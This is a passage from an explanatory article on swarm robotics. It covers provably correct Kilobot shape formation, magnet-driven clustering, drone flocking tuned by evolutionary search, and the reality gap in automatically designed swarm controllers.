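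In Gauci's simulations, the 2014 design also took about ten times as long to gather a thousand robots as a design in which each robot knew the positions of all the others.

The explanation matters more to someone who changes the robots. Upgrading to better-made wheels and more exact motors could remove the small errors that free robots from deadlock. An operator could also cause deadlock by setting robots down in neat back-to-back rows instead of scattering them. The results of the 2014 trials don't show either danger, but both follow directly from the four-robot arrangement. Knowing the cause also makes it easier to find remedies. On the triangular grid, Daymude and colleagues had any robot that had been blocked for several steps turn on the spot, which freed the group. But this requires memory, and with 200 robots it took more than three times as long as using random sensor errors at the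 best rate.

Nobody has yet proved that robots with realistic errors will gather, even on average. Such a proof would usually rely on a quantity that keeps falling until the group has formed. Daymude and colleagues found that their grid swarms sometimes broke up again on the way to a single cluster, which makes such a quantity hard to find. Designers who want a guarantee can instead give the robots more abilities and choose rules that they can prove correct from the start.

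## A thousand robots forming a shape: designed from a proof

Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal (2014), in *Programmable Self-assembly in a Thousand-Robot Swarm*, took this second approach. They wrote an algorithm, proved that it makes a group of robots fill any shape from a large class, and ran it on 1,024 robots. Most swarms at the time had 10 to 50 robots.

Each robot, called a Kilobot, is 3.3 centimetres wide and contains about 14 dollars' worth of parts. Two vibration motors make it slide forwards or turn, but it drifts off course and cannot measure how far it has gone. It sends messages by bouncing infrared light off the table to any robot within 10 centimetres. The receiver can estimate the sender's distance, but not its direction, from the brightness of the light. Unlike the robots with the one-bit sensor, a Kilobot has a processor and a memory, so it can carry out a plan in stages.

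### Three basic behaviours

Rubenstein and his co-authors assembled the algorithm from three behaviours, or "primitives", that other researchers had already used.

The first is edge-following, in which a robot moves round the outside of a stationary group. It keeps measuring its distance from the robots on the edge and correcting its course, which compensates for its poor motors.

The second is a count of hops. A seed robot broadcasts the number 0, and every other robot takes the lowest number it receives and adds one. A robot with the number 7 is therefore seven hops from the seed by the shortest route through the group. A robot can also work out whether it is on the group's outer edge by comparing its number with its neighbours'.

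The third is localisation, by which a robot calculates its own position from its neighbours' positions. Suppose three stationary robots broadcast the coordinates (0, 0), (8, 0) and (0, 6), in centimetres, and a fourth robot measures distances of 10, 6 and 8 centimetres from them. The first two distances leave two possible positions, (8, 6) and (8, −6). The second is more than 14 centimetres from the third robot, so the fourth robot must be at (8, 6). Three stationary robots in a straight line would not be enough, because each would be equally far from a point and its mirror image across the line.

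### Filling the shape

The three behaviours combine as follows.

1. A person packs the robots together and places four seed robots against the group, to mark where the shape should begin and which way it should face. All the other robots have the same program, which includes a picture of the shape.
2. Robots on the outer edge set off at random moments, because they would block one another if they all left at once. Each follows the edge until it reaches the seeds. The robots behind it are then on the edge and can leave in turn.
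3. Near the seeds, the robot calculates its coordinates and compares them with the picture. If it is outside the shape, it keeps following the edge.
4. Once inside, it continues along the edge until it is about to leave the shape or comes up against a stationary robot with the same hop count. There it stops for good, and later arrivals can use it as a landmark.

The two stopping conditions make the robots build the shape in layers. The first robot with a given hop count crosses to the far side of the shape and stops at the boundary. The next one moves up behind it and stops, and so on until the layer is full.

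The picture describes the whole group, but nobody assigns each robot a place in it. Each robot only has to check whether its own coordinates fall inside the outline. Nagpal's laboratory calls such methods "global to local compilers" because they turn a description of the group into instructions for its members.

### What the proof covers

The proof applies to any shape in one piece without holes, subject to a few restrictions that edge-following requires. Most earlier methods of this kind confined robots to grid points. Kilobots can stop anywhere, so they may pack differently each time they form the same shape, and the proof has to hold for every possible packing.

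This lets an operator make a new shape by loading a new picture, without a new search, and know beforehand that the robots can't form a ring. The inventors of the one-bit controller could do neither. A comment, *Technical Problems With "Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm"* (2017), objects that this restriction limits the resemblance to self-assembly in living things. Engineers have since found ways around it. *A Centralized Planning and Distributed Execution Method for Shape Filling* (2025) describes an algorithm that forms shapes with holes by both adding and removing robots, and proves it correct. But the algorithm puts the robots back on a grid and relies on a central plan.

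The proof also assumes that someone has already chosen the shape. Rubenstein told National Geographic, in *A swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots*, that he would like robots to form a bridge when they reach water, as fire ants do, without being given a picture of one. He added that roboticists do not really understand how to do this.

A more immediate difficulty is that the mathematics describes idealised robots. Real Kilobots move imprecisely, misjudge distances and lose messages.

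### Twelve hours with 1,024 robots

The full swarm formed two different shapes in about twelve hours each, with one robot joining every 42 seconds on average. Rubenstein and his co-authors also ran eleven experiments with smaller groups. All thirteen runs produced the complete shape without anyone recharging or reprogramming a robot.

The researchers checked accuracy by comparing each robot's calculated coordinates with its true position, measured by an overhead camera. The shapes were close to the pictures but not perfect. Each robot calculates its position from neighbours whose own coordinates are slightly wrong, so errors can build up across the group and bend the whole shape. In ten runs where about a hundred robots formed the same rectangle, accuracy was similar each time, but the packing varied considerably.

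Two problems became serious only at this size. In a small group, an experimenter can spot a robot that veers to one side and correct it by hand. With a thousand robots this takes too long, so the algorithm has to tolerate poor calibration. Events that are rare for one robot also become routine for the group. If each robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a motor failure during a run, a group of ten will usually have none, but a group of 1,024 will have at least one in about 64 per cent of runs. A single failure can stop everything, because a robot that breaks down on the edge blocks all those behind it. A moving robot can also push a stationary one, which then goes on broadcasting its old coordinates, and newcomers that rely on them miscalculate their own positions.

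A Kilobot has no internal sensor that would detect either fault, so the team used neighbouring robots to detect them, a method it calls cooperative monitoring. Both faults show up in the measured distances between robots. An immobilised robot can then reset its motors and try again, or signal to the others to go round it. A robot that has been pushed can recalculate its position. The team also specified only the outline of the shape and left the robots' exact places open, which helped keep small position errors from spreading into large failures.

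Some effects did no lasting damage, but the idealised models had not predicted them. Queues formed behind slow robots. Robots following the edge of the starting group knocked stationary robots out of line, leaving sharp corners. These corners caused more collisions, which made the edge increasingly ragged. Nagpal said in a Harvard press release, *Autonomous robots* (2014), that "a simulation can only go so far", and that tests on real robots had helped the team recognise and prevent failures at this scale.

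Only two runs involved the full swarm, so confidence that it could form a third shape rests mainly on the proof. But the team found that high variability and rare errors could completely halt such an algorithm, so without the remedies the proof would have predicted the swarm's behaviour poorly. The proof did narrow the search for faults. If it is sound and a run stalls, the cause must be something the mathematics left out, not the rules themselves. Gauci had no such assurance when his smaller searches produced rings.

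### Removing robots instead of adding them

Understanding the mechanism also explained why the swarm was slow. The shape grows in layers, so few robots can join it at once, and the time needed rises in proportion to the total number of robots. The robots follow edges reliably only at low speed, and the slowest robot in a queue holds up the rest.

Gauci, Nagpal and Rubenstein therefore reversed the procedure in *Programmable Self-Disassembly for Shape Formation in Large-Scale Robot Collectives*. They packed as many as 725 Kilobots together and had each one calculate its coordinates without moving. The robots outside the shape then left by moving towards or away from a lamp. Many robots can leave at once, and they do not need to steer accurately. For a square starting group, the time needed should grow only with the square root of the number of robots, so four times as many robots would take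 twice as long.

Forming a wrench this way took about 40 minutes, compared with about six hours for the earlier assembly. The shorter time seems to cover only the departure of the surplus robots, after all the robots had spent about 40 minutes calculating coordinates and another ten agreeing to start. Including those steps, the new method would take about an hour and a half, which is still four times as fast. The new wrench was also almost free of the marked bend in the old one. However, the method is wasteful, since only about half of the 714 robots ended up in the wrench.

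Geometry again shows in advance which shapes will work. Every surplus robot needs a clear straight path towards the lamp or away from it, and a quick calculation on the outline finds the lamp positions that allow this, if any exist. If a shape has no such position, some surplus robots could escape only by luck.

The weak point was how the robots agreed to start. Each robot counted its hops from the nearest robot without coordinates, just as it counted hops from a seed, and robots without coordinates broadcast 0. A single 0 kept the numbers low throughout the group. Once the last 0 disappeared, the numbers climbed past a threshold and the surplus robots could begin to leave. This works as long as every robot eventually gets its coordinates. In one run, a robot with a low battery switched off, leaving two neighbours at the edge of the group without enough landmarks. Hundreds of robots would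 have waited indefinitely for those two, so the experimenters removed the pair by hand. Gauci and colleagues suggest requiring only a high percentage of robots to be ready.

### Predicting when robots will cluster

A proof can also predict the overall state of a group without specifying its shape. In *Programming Active Cohesive Granular Matter with Mechanically Induced Phase Changes*, Li, Dutta and colleagues (2020) began with particles on a triangular grid. From time to time, each particle picks a neighbouring point at random. If that point is empty, the particle moves there with probability λ⁻ⁿ, where *n* is its current number of neighbours and λ is an adjustable parameter representing the strength of attraction. For a particle with three neighbours, the probability of moving to an empty point it has picked is 1 in 216 when λ is 6, and about 97% when λ is 1.01.

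In the long run, each additional pair of neighbours makes an arrangement λ times as likely. But there are far more scattered arrangements than compact ones, so the particles gather only if λ is large enough to outweigh the difference. Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently large group almost certainly forms a dense cluster when λ is above 5.66, and almost certainly stays dispersed when λ is between 0.98 and 1.02, so weak attraction is not enough. The proof does not cover the values in between, where simulations indicate that the whole group switches suddenly from dispersed to clustered. A related equation from physics puts this tipping point at about 1.33.

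The physical robots do no computation. Each has a vibration motor mounted on two toothbrush heads, which drives it round in rough circles, and loose magnets round its rim that always turn to attract its neighbours. The strength of the magnets corresponds to λ. Thirty robots stayed dispersed when the pull of their magnets equalled the weight of 5 grams, and gathered when it equalled the weight of 19 grams. The theory alone could not determine which magnets to use, because to convert grams into values of λ, the team had to measure how often robots broke away from their neighbours in a simulation calibrated on the real machines.

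After this conversion, the share of simulated robots in the largest cluster agreed well with the theory. However, the clusters were less compact than predicted. In theory, a cluster four times as large has an edge twice as long, but in simulations with 400 robots the edge was about two and a half times as long. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the arena's walls and the limited number of robots, and partly to the robots' circular paths, which break the theory's assumption that every movement is reversible. Magnets that don't match the formula exactly matter less, because the proof still holds if a robot's chance of breaking away is within fixed multiples of λ⁻ⁿ.

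A correct forecast of clustering also doesn't guarantee that the cluster will be useful. Li and colleagues put an object in the arena for the robots to push. In 76 of 100 simulations with strong magnets, the cluster quickly pushed it to the boundary, but in the other 24 the cluster formed elsewhere and never touched it. Temporarily switching off the attraction, so that the cluster dissolved and re-formed, raised the success rate by 15 to 20 percentage points.

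### Making proofs fit real robots

Proofs about simple robots often assume that the robots act one at a time and never run short of energy. Some theorists try to remove such unrealistic assumptions from many algorithms at once. *Collaborating in Motion*, a dissertation on materials made of many tiny robots, presents two protocols that adapt such algorithms for robots that act simultaneously and have limited energy. The adapted algorithms remain correct if the originals follow certain conventions.

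Coppola (2021), in *Automatic Design of Verifiable Robot Swarms*, looks for flaws in the rules before any robot runs them. He divides the group's goal into conditions that a single robot can sense, so that the group has reached its goal when every robot's condition holds. He then checks the rules for deadlocks and for livelocks, in which the robots keep moving without ever finishing. To improve the rules, he uses a model of what one robot senses and does, so the work of evaluating each candidate set of rules depends on the number of situations a robot can meet, not the size of the swarm.

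The hardware can still impose its own conditions. Coppola helped develop a method for tiny drones to locate one another through radio messages, in any light and in tight spaces. The method fails when two drones fly parallel to each other, as they would under Reynolds's second rule.

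## Flocking drones: known rules, tuned by search

Reynolds's rules produce a convincing flock on screen, but real drones that follow similar rules tend to oscillate and may collide. Physicists in Budapest worked for years before they could fly thirty drones outdoors as one flock, with no leader and no control from the ground. They wrote the rules and could explain each one, but a computer chose most of the numbers in them.

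### Why rules for simulated birds fail on aircraft

A boid always knows exactly where its neighbours are. Virágh, Vásárhelyi and colleagues (2013), in *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots*, built a simulator that includes the main ways in which a drone is worse off:

- A neighbour's position may be up to two seconds old by the time a drone has received and processed it.
- A drone takes about a second to make most of a change in velocity, and its acceleration cannot exceed 6 m/s².
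- Its GPS receiver is wrong by more than 2.5 metres half the time, and it gets new readings only five times a second.
- Its radio has a limited range, and gusts of wind push it about.

Delay is especially dangerous. If position reports arrive a second late, two drones that have drifted too close will keep backing away from each other for a second after the gap is wide enough. Whatever holds the flock together then pulls them back, again a second too late, so they swing back and forth. In simulation, ten drones with a one-second delay oscillated this way as they flew towards a target.

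The remedy was Reynolds's second rule, matching the velocity of neighbours, which damps the swings as friction would. Virágh and colleagues found that stronger alignment made the flock steadier but also slower, and at extreme strengths drones that started at rest hardly moved. Random disturbances also steadied a hovering flock by stopping the drones from swinging in time with one another. Nine real quadcopters then flew for twenty minutes inside a 120-metre square at about 3.5 m/s, and the small oscillations near the edges soon died out. However, the method did not extend to speeds above 4 m/s.

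### Matching velocity by braking distance

Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018), in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, blamed this speed limit on how the earlier model handled acceleration. Its alignment rule weakened with distance in the same way at every speed, but a fast drone needs more room to brake than a slow one. A drone braking at a constant rate *a* can lose a speed of √(2*ar*) over a distance *r*. At 4 m/s², it needs 8 metres to lose 8 m/s, but 32 metres to lose 16 m/s.

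The new rule uses this braking curve as a limit on how much two drones' velocities may differ at a given distance. Each drone corrects its velocity only when the difference exceeds the limit, and in proportion to the excess. Very close to the stopping point, the curve switches to gentler braking. The rule also allows a small velocity difference at any distance.

At every moment, each drone adds up four velocities to decide where to go next:

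1. **Its own motion.** It keeps flying in its present direction at the flock's chosen speed.
2. **Repulsion.** If a neighbour is closer than a set distance, the drone moves away from it, faster the closer the neighbour is.
3. **Alignment.** It reduces any difference in velocity that exceeds the braking curve.
4. **Walls and obstacles.** The program places an imaginary drone at the nearest point of each wall, flying inwards, and the real drone aligns with it using another braking curve. At an obstacle, the imaginary drone flies outwards.

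If the total exceeds a maximum speed, the drone keeps the direction and reduces the speed. Reynolds's third rule, staying close to neighbours, is missing because the walls of the arena keep the flock together.

The formulas have eleven adjustable parameters: two for repulsion (its range and strength), five for alignment (including the assumed braking rate), and four for the walls.

### One score for six goals

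Gauci and colleagues could try every combination of four wheel speeds on a fine grid. Vásárhelyi and colleagues had eleven numbers to set, and even ten values for each would make a hundred billion combinations. They used an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES, which scores a batch of candidates and concentrates the next batch around the best ones. Each search ran for 150 rounds of 100 candidates, and each candidate was tested in a simulated ten-minute flight of 100 drones. A search took between two and six days on a supercomputer.

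The score was the product of six marks, each between 0 and 1, for avoiding collisions, staying inside the walls, flying in the same direction as neighbouring drones, keeping to the chosen speed, staying in reasonably large clusters and leaving no drone out of contact. A flock that failed completely at one goal therefore scored 0, however well it did on the others, and one that got 0.9 on every mark scored only 0.53.

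Even so, the score penalised collisions only lightly. It counted two drones as colliding when they came within 3 metres of each other, and its formula implies that a single one-second collision among 100 drones in ten minutes lowers the score by only about 2 per cent. Vásárhelyi and colleagues explain that with a steeper penalty, the search could not have found which way to improve a poor design. They add that the search tends to pack the drones as densely as possible, because this improves alignment and contact, and so leaves little margin for safety. They therefore strengthened the repulsion by hand before flying real drones. They could do this because they knew what each parameter did, and the score alone could not have shown them the right correction.

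The search's users had assumed that drones should repel each other strongly at short range, but gentler repulsion that begins further away scored better. Virágh and colleagues had already partly explained why. When positions are uncertain by metres, steep repulsion turns small errors into violent movements. Bansal, Sethi and colleagues later searched for settings in their own simulator, in *Drone Flocking Optimization using NSGA-II and Principal Component Analysis*, and found that strong, short-range repulsion does work better when there is no delay or noise. Tuning the flock in an ideal simulation would therefore have produced the wrong kind of repulsion for real drones.

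Bansal and colleagues also searched with no limits on the eleven numbers or on a twelfth they had added for the walls. The winning flock flew in a tight circle round the centre of the arena and never touched a wall. It got an excellent score, because the score doesn't depend on where the flock goes, but this behaviour is useless for most purposes. It also relied on drones aligning with others far beyond radio range. The researchers then restricted the numbers to realistic ranges, which again required knowing what the numbers meant.

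They also object that the single score hides a choice between goals. When they scored speed and wall avoidance separately from the other four goals, the search returned a range of flocks. The flock at one extreme scored 0.89 for speed and wall avoidance but 0.11 for the rest, while the flock at the other scored 0.07 and 0.90. Multiplying all the scores together would make both flocks look like failures, although an operator might want the first for getting through a narrow passage quickly and the second for a long journey together.

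### Thirty drones outdoors

Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew thirty quadcopters at the same altitude and at speeds of 4, 6 and 8 m/s, in square arenas 200 to 260 metres wide. The walls and obstacles existed only as coordinates in the drones' computers. Flights lasted ten to fifteen minutes in winds of up to about 40 km/h, and no drones collided or oscillated seriously. The average distance to the nearest neighbour was between 12 and 30 metres. The closest approaches were about 5 metres, and positioning errors were 2 to 3 metres.

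Drones typically received only 40 to 80 per cent of the messages sent over the radio link by nearby drones in the flock, and long gaps became common beyond about 50 metres. But reception was best between close neighbours, whose positions matter most for avoiding collisions, and each drone estimated where the others had moved since their last message. The simulations had assumed a deliberately pessimistic constant delay of one second, so the real flights were easier than the simulations in this respect.

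Without obstacles, the flock settled into either flying back and forth along the diagonal of the square or circling inside the walls. None of the rules specifies either pattern. When the experimenters added obstacles, the flock split around them and its paths became irregular, but the smallest distances between drones stayed about the same.

These flights are good evidence that thirty drones can flock at the speeds tested, but they were too short to show that collisions are rare. The researchers ran each setting 100 times in simulation, and collisions occasionally occurred, though those runs used the weaker repulsion that the search had chosen.

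### What happens when the drones become faster

The same rules produced flocks at much higher speeds in simulation, but only after a new search for each speed. The higher speeds also required a longer radio range and a larger arena.

| Speed (m/s) | Radio range (m) | Arena width (m) | Best score | Average score in repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 250 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 80 | 250 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
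| 8 | 80 | 250 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 160 | 500 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 320 | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

The arena width in the first three rows is in some doubt, because Bansal and colleagues came closer to the reported averages when they ran the published simulator with an arena 500 metres wide.

Each speed had its own search, so these results show that good settings exist at each speed. They are no evidence that settings tuned for 4 m/s would work at 8 m/s, and there are reasons to doubt it. Bansal and colleagues report that the best settings changed drastically with the communication delay and the size of the arena. On their project's web page, Vásárhelyi and colleagues compare a slightly mistuned flock to a drunk person and say that it "will also fail shortly". They also warn that using the model on a different kind of vehicle requires a new search, and that doing this safely requires deep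 understanding and substantial experience.

Faster drones are more likely to collide because they travel farther before their neighbours receive their positions, and they need more room to stop. With a communication delay of one second, a drone at 4 m/s has moved 4 metres since it reported its position, but one at 32 m/s has moved 32 metres. Braking distance grows faster still, with the square of the speed. At 32 m/s the simulated flock averaged about 3.5 collisions per run. These disappeared when the researchers cut the delay below one second, provided that the radio range was more than about 240 metres. The designers could tell from the braking curve which way to change the system, but they still needed the search to find the settings.

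Larger flocks have a different problem. When a large flock reaches a wall, the drones behind press towards those in front, and the gaps at the front shrink. Vásárhelyi and colleagues suggest placing obstacles inside the arena to relieve this pressure. They simulated up to 1,000 drones but present these runs as video examples, without collision statistics.

Real flights have since grown larger. *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (2024) describes an algorithm for drones that share the same airspace, where some can have priority over others. It reports an outdoor demonstration with 100 drones in a circle 250 metres wide, and stable simulations with up to 5,000. The claim that the method is safe and works across a range of speeds is based on the simulations.

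Designers can also extend these methods by learning from data what they have so far written by hand. In the last part of his thesis, Coppola trains a neural network to estimate how well a whole swarm is doing from what its robots sense, and a second model of how one robot's situation changes from moment to moment. The two models can then guide the search for better behaviour and help to check it for flaws. He reports effective controllers in several case studies, but an estimate of how well the group is doing does not guarantee that two fast drones will never collide. Bansal and colleagues propose that each drone learn to make its own decisions by trial and reward while a human operator chooses between an agile and a cohesive flock.

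### Mapping instead of tuning

Tuning finds one good combination of settings and reveals little about the others. In *Indirect Swarm Control*, Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2023) instead kept a rule fixed and charted how the group behaves as other quantities change. They call the result a phase diagram, after the charts that show whether water is ice, liquid or vapour at a given temperature and pressure.

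Their simulated ground robots drive at a constant speed and turn left or right depending on whether they see another robot, as in Vega and Nowzari's circling example. The charts cover the number of robots, their speed, their turning rate, and the range and opening angle of their sensors. Depending on these quantities, the same rule produced six kinds of group behaviour. The robots might form a steady rotating circle, called a mill, or one that pulsed, or one that kept collapsing and re-forming. They might also form a rough ellipse, break into separate groups or move about without any order. The researchers drew some of the boundaries between these behaviours by eye.

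For the mill they could replace part of the chart with a formula. In a perfect mill, *N* robots are equally spaced round a circle, and each has the next one exactly at the limit of its sensor's range, γ. The radius of the circle must then be

*R* = γ / (2 sin(π/*N*))

The sensor's opening angle must be 360°/*N*, and the circle a robot would drive on its own must have a radius of at most *R*. For example, twelve robots with a sensor range of 1 metre need an opening angle of 30 degrees and form a circle of radius 1.93 metres. If they turn at half a radian per second, the guarantee holds up to a speed of about 0.97 m/s. An engineer who wants to fit faster motors can therefore calculate this speed limit beforehand, which tuning at the old speed would not reveal.

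But the guarantee is only that a perfect mill, once formed, will persist if nothing disturbs it, not that scattered robots will form one. In simulation they often did, but near the edge of the permitted region some groups eventually fell apart. Vega and colleagues conclude that no known method guarantees a mill without trial and error. Their charts also come from simulation, and each can show only two of the five quantities. Charting all eleven numbers of the drone model would not be feasible, but one can still chart a few quantities around a tuned design, as Vásárhelyi and colleagues did with delay and radio range.

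Vega and colleagues checked one prediction on real robots. According to their chart, it takes at least nine robots with 12-degree sensors to form a good mill, and experiments with four to eleven robots confirmed this. The chart also predicts that the mill grows as robots join, until at 31 it becomes too large to hold together and breaks into smaller groups. They had only eleven robots, so they could not test that.

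## Swarm controllers written by an optimiser, and the gap between simulation and reality

The designers of the Budapest drones wrote the flocking rules and had a computer choose most of the parameter values. In automatic off-line design, the computer produces the rules as well. A person defines a score for how well the swarm performs its mission, an optimiser tests many controllers in simulation, and the best one goes onto the robots unchanged. The design is "off-line" because the search ends before the robots start work.

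Birattari, Ligot and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, illustrate the idea with an imaginary gardening business whose owner, Fiorella, takes her swarm to three or four gardens a day. Customers describe the garden and the job on a web form, and computers design a controller while she drives. When she arrives, she has no time to test the controller and redesign it if it works badly. The drone team could strengthen the repulsion by hand after their search, but Fiorella cannot make such corrections. Someone with only one mission would do better to design by hand or supervise the search, because building an automatic method is worth the work only if it is used for many missions.

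The ban on intervention makes this a stricter test of black-box search than the earlier cases. Birattari and colleagues complain that researchers often run a search, look at the resulting behaviour, adjust the score or the method, and repeat until they are satisfied. Because these researchers publish only the final version, readers cannot tell how much of the success came from the search and how much from the researchers' insight.

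Fiorella depends entirely on her simulator. Her main risk is the reality gap, the difference between simulation and the physical world that makes a design perform worse on real robots.

### One mission and two kinds of search

One of the missions that researchers have used to test such methods takes place in a twelve-sided arena of about 5 square metres with a grey floor. On the floor are a black circle and a white circle, each 60 centimetres across, and a lamp shines from the side nearer the black one. Twenty e-pucks have two minutes to gather on the black circle. The score is

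*F* = *N*(1) + *N*(2) + … + *N*(1,200)

where *N*(*t*) is the number of robots on the black circle at step *t*, and a step lasts a tenth of a second. The highest possible score is 24,000. If all the robots arrive after one minute and stay there, they score 12,000. The score rewards an early arrival but contains no hint of how to achieve it.

These e-pucks can sense more than the ones with the one-bit sensor. They have eight proximity sensors, eight light sensors and three sensors that distinguish black, grey and white floor, as well as a board that detects the distance and direction of other robots within 70 centimetres. With this many inputs, there are far too many possible controllers to test them all.

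One family of methods, neuroevolution, uses a neural network as the controller and evolves its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each sensor reading affects each wheel. A simple example is EvoStick, whose networks have 24 inputs, two outputs and 50 adjustable numbers. It works as follows:

1. The program creates 100 networks with random weights.
2. It tests each network in ten simulated runs, with the same network in every robot.
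3. It keeps the 20 best networks and makes 80 new ones by adding random amounts to the weights of those 20.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it has used up its budget of simulations, then tests the final networks again and picks the best.

A budget of 200,000 simulated runs allows about two hundred generations. The winning controller is a list of 50 numbers, and it is hard to tell from them what the robot will do.

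The other family, modular design, builds controllers from ready-made parts. *AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) introduced a method that assembles these parts into a probabilistic finite state machine. The robot does one thing at a time and switches to another when some condition holds, sometimes by chance. The first version, Vanilla, gives the optimiser six behaviours: explore, stop, approach or avoid the light, and approach or avoid other robots. There are also six conditions for switching: black, grey or white floor, many or few neighbours, and a fixed probability. A controller can have up to four states, with up to four transitions out of each.

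Vanilla's optimiser, F-Race, generates a set of random state machines and tests them on a series of simulated starting arrangements. It drops a machine as soon as another has done significantly better, so it uses most of its simulation runs on promising candidates.

In *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015) give a small state machine as an example of the format. They wrote it themselves to illustrate the notation, rather than generating it with an optimiser, but it can be tried on the mission above.

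| State | What the robot does | When it changes state |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Drives towards nearby robots | Stops if the floor is black |
| Stop | Stands still | Returns to attraction if the floor is grey, or with a probability of 25 per cent at each step on any floor |

On grey floor, the robots drive towards one another. On black floor, a robot alternates between standing still for four steps on average and moving for one, so it travels at about a fifth of its normal speed. A group that drifts onto the black circle will therefore tend to linger there. But nothing in the table leads robots to the circle, and a group could just as well form on grey floor and stay there. Adding a state in which robots drive towards the lamp would probably help, since the black circle is on that side.

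Nobody could make this diagnosis by reading 50 weights, but the table describes only the individual agent. Predicting how many of the twenty robots will be on the circle after two minutes still requires a simulation.

### Optimisers against human experts

*An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) compared both automatic methods with human designers. Five researchers with about two years' experience of swarm robotics each invented a mission without knowing which modules Vanilla uses. Each then wrote a controller for a colleague's mission in any way they liked, and on another day built a controller for a different colleague's mission using only Vanilla's modules.

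The experts had four hours for each controller. They could watch simulations but not test anything on real robots. For each mission, the automatic methods had 200,000 simulated runs, which took about 2 hours and 20 minutes on a cluster of 400 processor cores. Twenty real e-pucks then ran each method's controller ten times on each mission.

| Mission | Result on the real robots |
|---|---|
| Gather in a shelter with walls on three sides | The experts using modules and Vanilla did best, and EvoStick lost much of its simulated performance |
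| Form a connected network covering as much floor as possible | The experts using modules and EvoStick did best |
| Cover the arena but avoid three black areas | All methods were within a few centimetres of one another |
| Cover a white square and the edge of a black circle | EvoStick did much worse than the others and failed completely in four of its ten runs |
| Gather on a black circle near a lamp | Vanilla did slightly better than both sets of expert designs and much better than EvoStick |

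Over all five missions, the experts using modules came first and Vanilla second. EvoStick and the experts writing freely did significantly worse than both. The experts had expected to do better without restrictions. Their freely written controllers also lost more performance on the real robots than those they built from modules, so the reality gap affects controllers designed by people as well as those produced by automatic search.

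The experts had beaten Vanilla with the same modules, which suggested that Vanilla's optimiser was missing good combinations. Francesca and colleagues therefore replaced only the optimiser. The new version, Chocolate, runs F-Race repeatedly, generating most new candidates close to the survivors of the previous race. In new robot runs on the same five missions, Chocolate did significantly better overall than both Vanilla and the experts using modules.

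This shows that a search can outperform competent researchers who have four hours and no robots to test on, but it is weaker evidence of the best that people could do. The five experts came from one laboratory and co-authored the study, and only one of them worked on each mission under each condition, so differences between methods may partly reflect differences between people. The experts also had only one attempt, whereas the researchers created Chocolate after seeing where Vanilla had fallen short on these missions.

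### Rankings that disappear on real robots

EvoStick might have done badly because its search was crude rather than because its controllers were neural networks. Francesca and colleagues had already tested one version of this idea by combining EvoStick's network with Vanilla's optimiser, F-Race. The combination did no better than EvoStick at either gathering or foraging, so F-Race cannot explain why Vanilla did better. However, the robot tests used only ten controllers per method for each task.

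Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, then tried more powerful searches. They compared EvoStick with eight variants of three well-known algorithms, including CMA-ES, which had tuned the drones, and NEAT, which changes the network's connections as well as its weights. Some variants used a larger network with about 350 weights. The comparison also included Chocolate and an unoptimised random walk, in which a robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on.

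The five missions were:

- gathering on either one of two black areas;
- gathering on a single black area by the end of the run;
- making round trips between food sources and a nest;
- entering a shelter;
- passing through a gate from north to south, with a point off for each crossing in the wrong direction.

Each design method produced ten controllers per mission, using up to 200,000 simulated runs for each controller. All the methods added noise to the simulated sensors and motors and varied the starting positions, which are the standard precautions against the reality gap. The researchers then tested the controllers in simulation and on twenty real e-pucks.

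In simulation, the neural networks did about as well as Chocolate, and sometimes better, and every design method clearly beat the random walk. On the real robots, the random walk scored about the same as in simulation, but the networks did only marginally better than it, and the few differences between the neuroevolution methods disappeared. Chocolate's performance dropped far less than the networks' did, and it did significantly better than all of them.

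The simulated score forecasts how well the robots will perform. For the neural networks, it was wrong about the level of performance and useless for choosing between methods. Someone in Fiorella's position might have picked the network with the highest simulated score and ended up with a swarm barely better than one that wandered at random.

Films of the robots helped explain the losses. In simulation, robots controlled by neural networks often moved in orderly circles. The real robots' paths were squashed and irregular, and the robots bunched together, mostly against the walls. Hasselmann and colleagues give two likely reasons. The simulated robots slide past walls and one another too easily, but real ones get stuck. The simulated robots are also identical, whereas real robots' sensors and motors differ slightly. Both problems were worse where robots were crowded.

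### Why a narrower choice can transfer better

Hasselmann and colleagues attribute these results to overfitting, in which a model adapts to accidental features of its training data and then does badly on new data. For a swarm controller, the simulator serves as the training data. The search keeps whatever raises the score, including any behaviour that works only because simulated robots slide along walls. A neural network can respond to its sensors in a huge variety of ways, so the search has many opportunities to exploit such quirks of the simulator. Chocolate has fewer opportunities because it can only combine a handful of behaviours.

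The restriction may exclude the best possible controller. A narrow set of designs introduces a systematic error, or bias, but it also reduces variance, which is how much the result depends on the particular data used to find it. Statisticians call this the bias–variance trade-off. The drones fit this pattern. CMA-ES found useful settings when it had to choose eleven numbers within rules that people had written, but the same algorithm did badly on real robots when it had to choose every weight of a network.

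All the methods used the same simulator, so its errors alone cannot explain why some lost more performance than others. Hasselmann and colleagues also take the steady score of the random walk as evidence that the simulator was reasonably accurate. But random-walk robots keep turning away from obstacles, so they probably spend little time in crowds, where the simulator was least accurate. Their steady score is therefore weak evidence about the conditions that mattered.

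Chocolate's modules may have transferred well because they were good, and not because there were few of them. People had written obstacle avoidance into all its behaviours except stopping, and this may have kept the robots from getting stuck. Hasselmann and colleagues did not test an equally small set of designs that nobody had chosen for being sensible, which would be needed to separate the two explanations. The human experts' results do not settle the question either, because the experts did better with the same modules.

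In a doctoral thesis, Ligot supports the overfitting explanation by testing controllers in a "pseudo-reality", a second simulator that differs from the one used to design them. If performance drops between two simulators, the cause cannot be anything special about the physical world. Ligot also compared several forecasts based on pseudo-reality with a large collection of results from earlier studies, and found that they predicted real performance more accurately than the usual method. Fiorella could run such a check without knowing how her swarm works.

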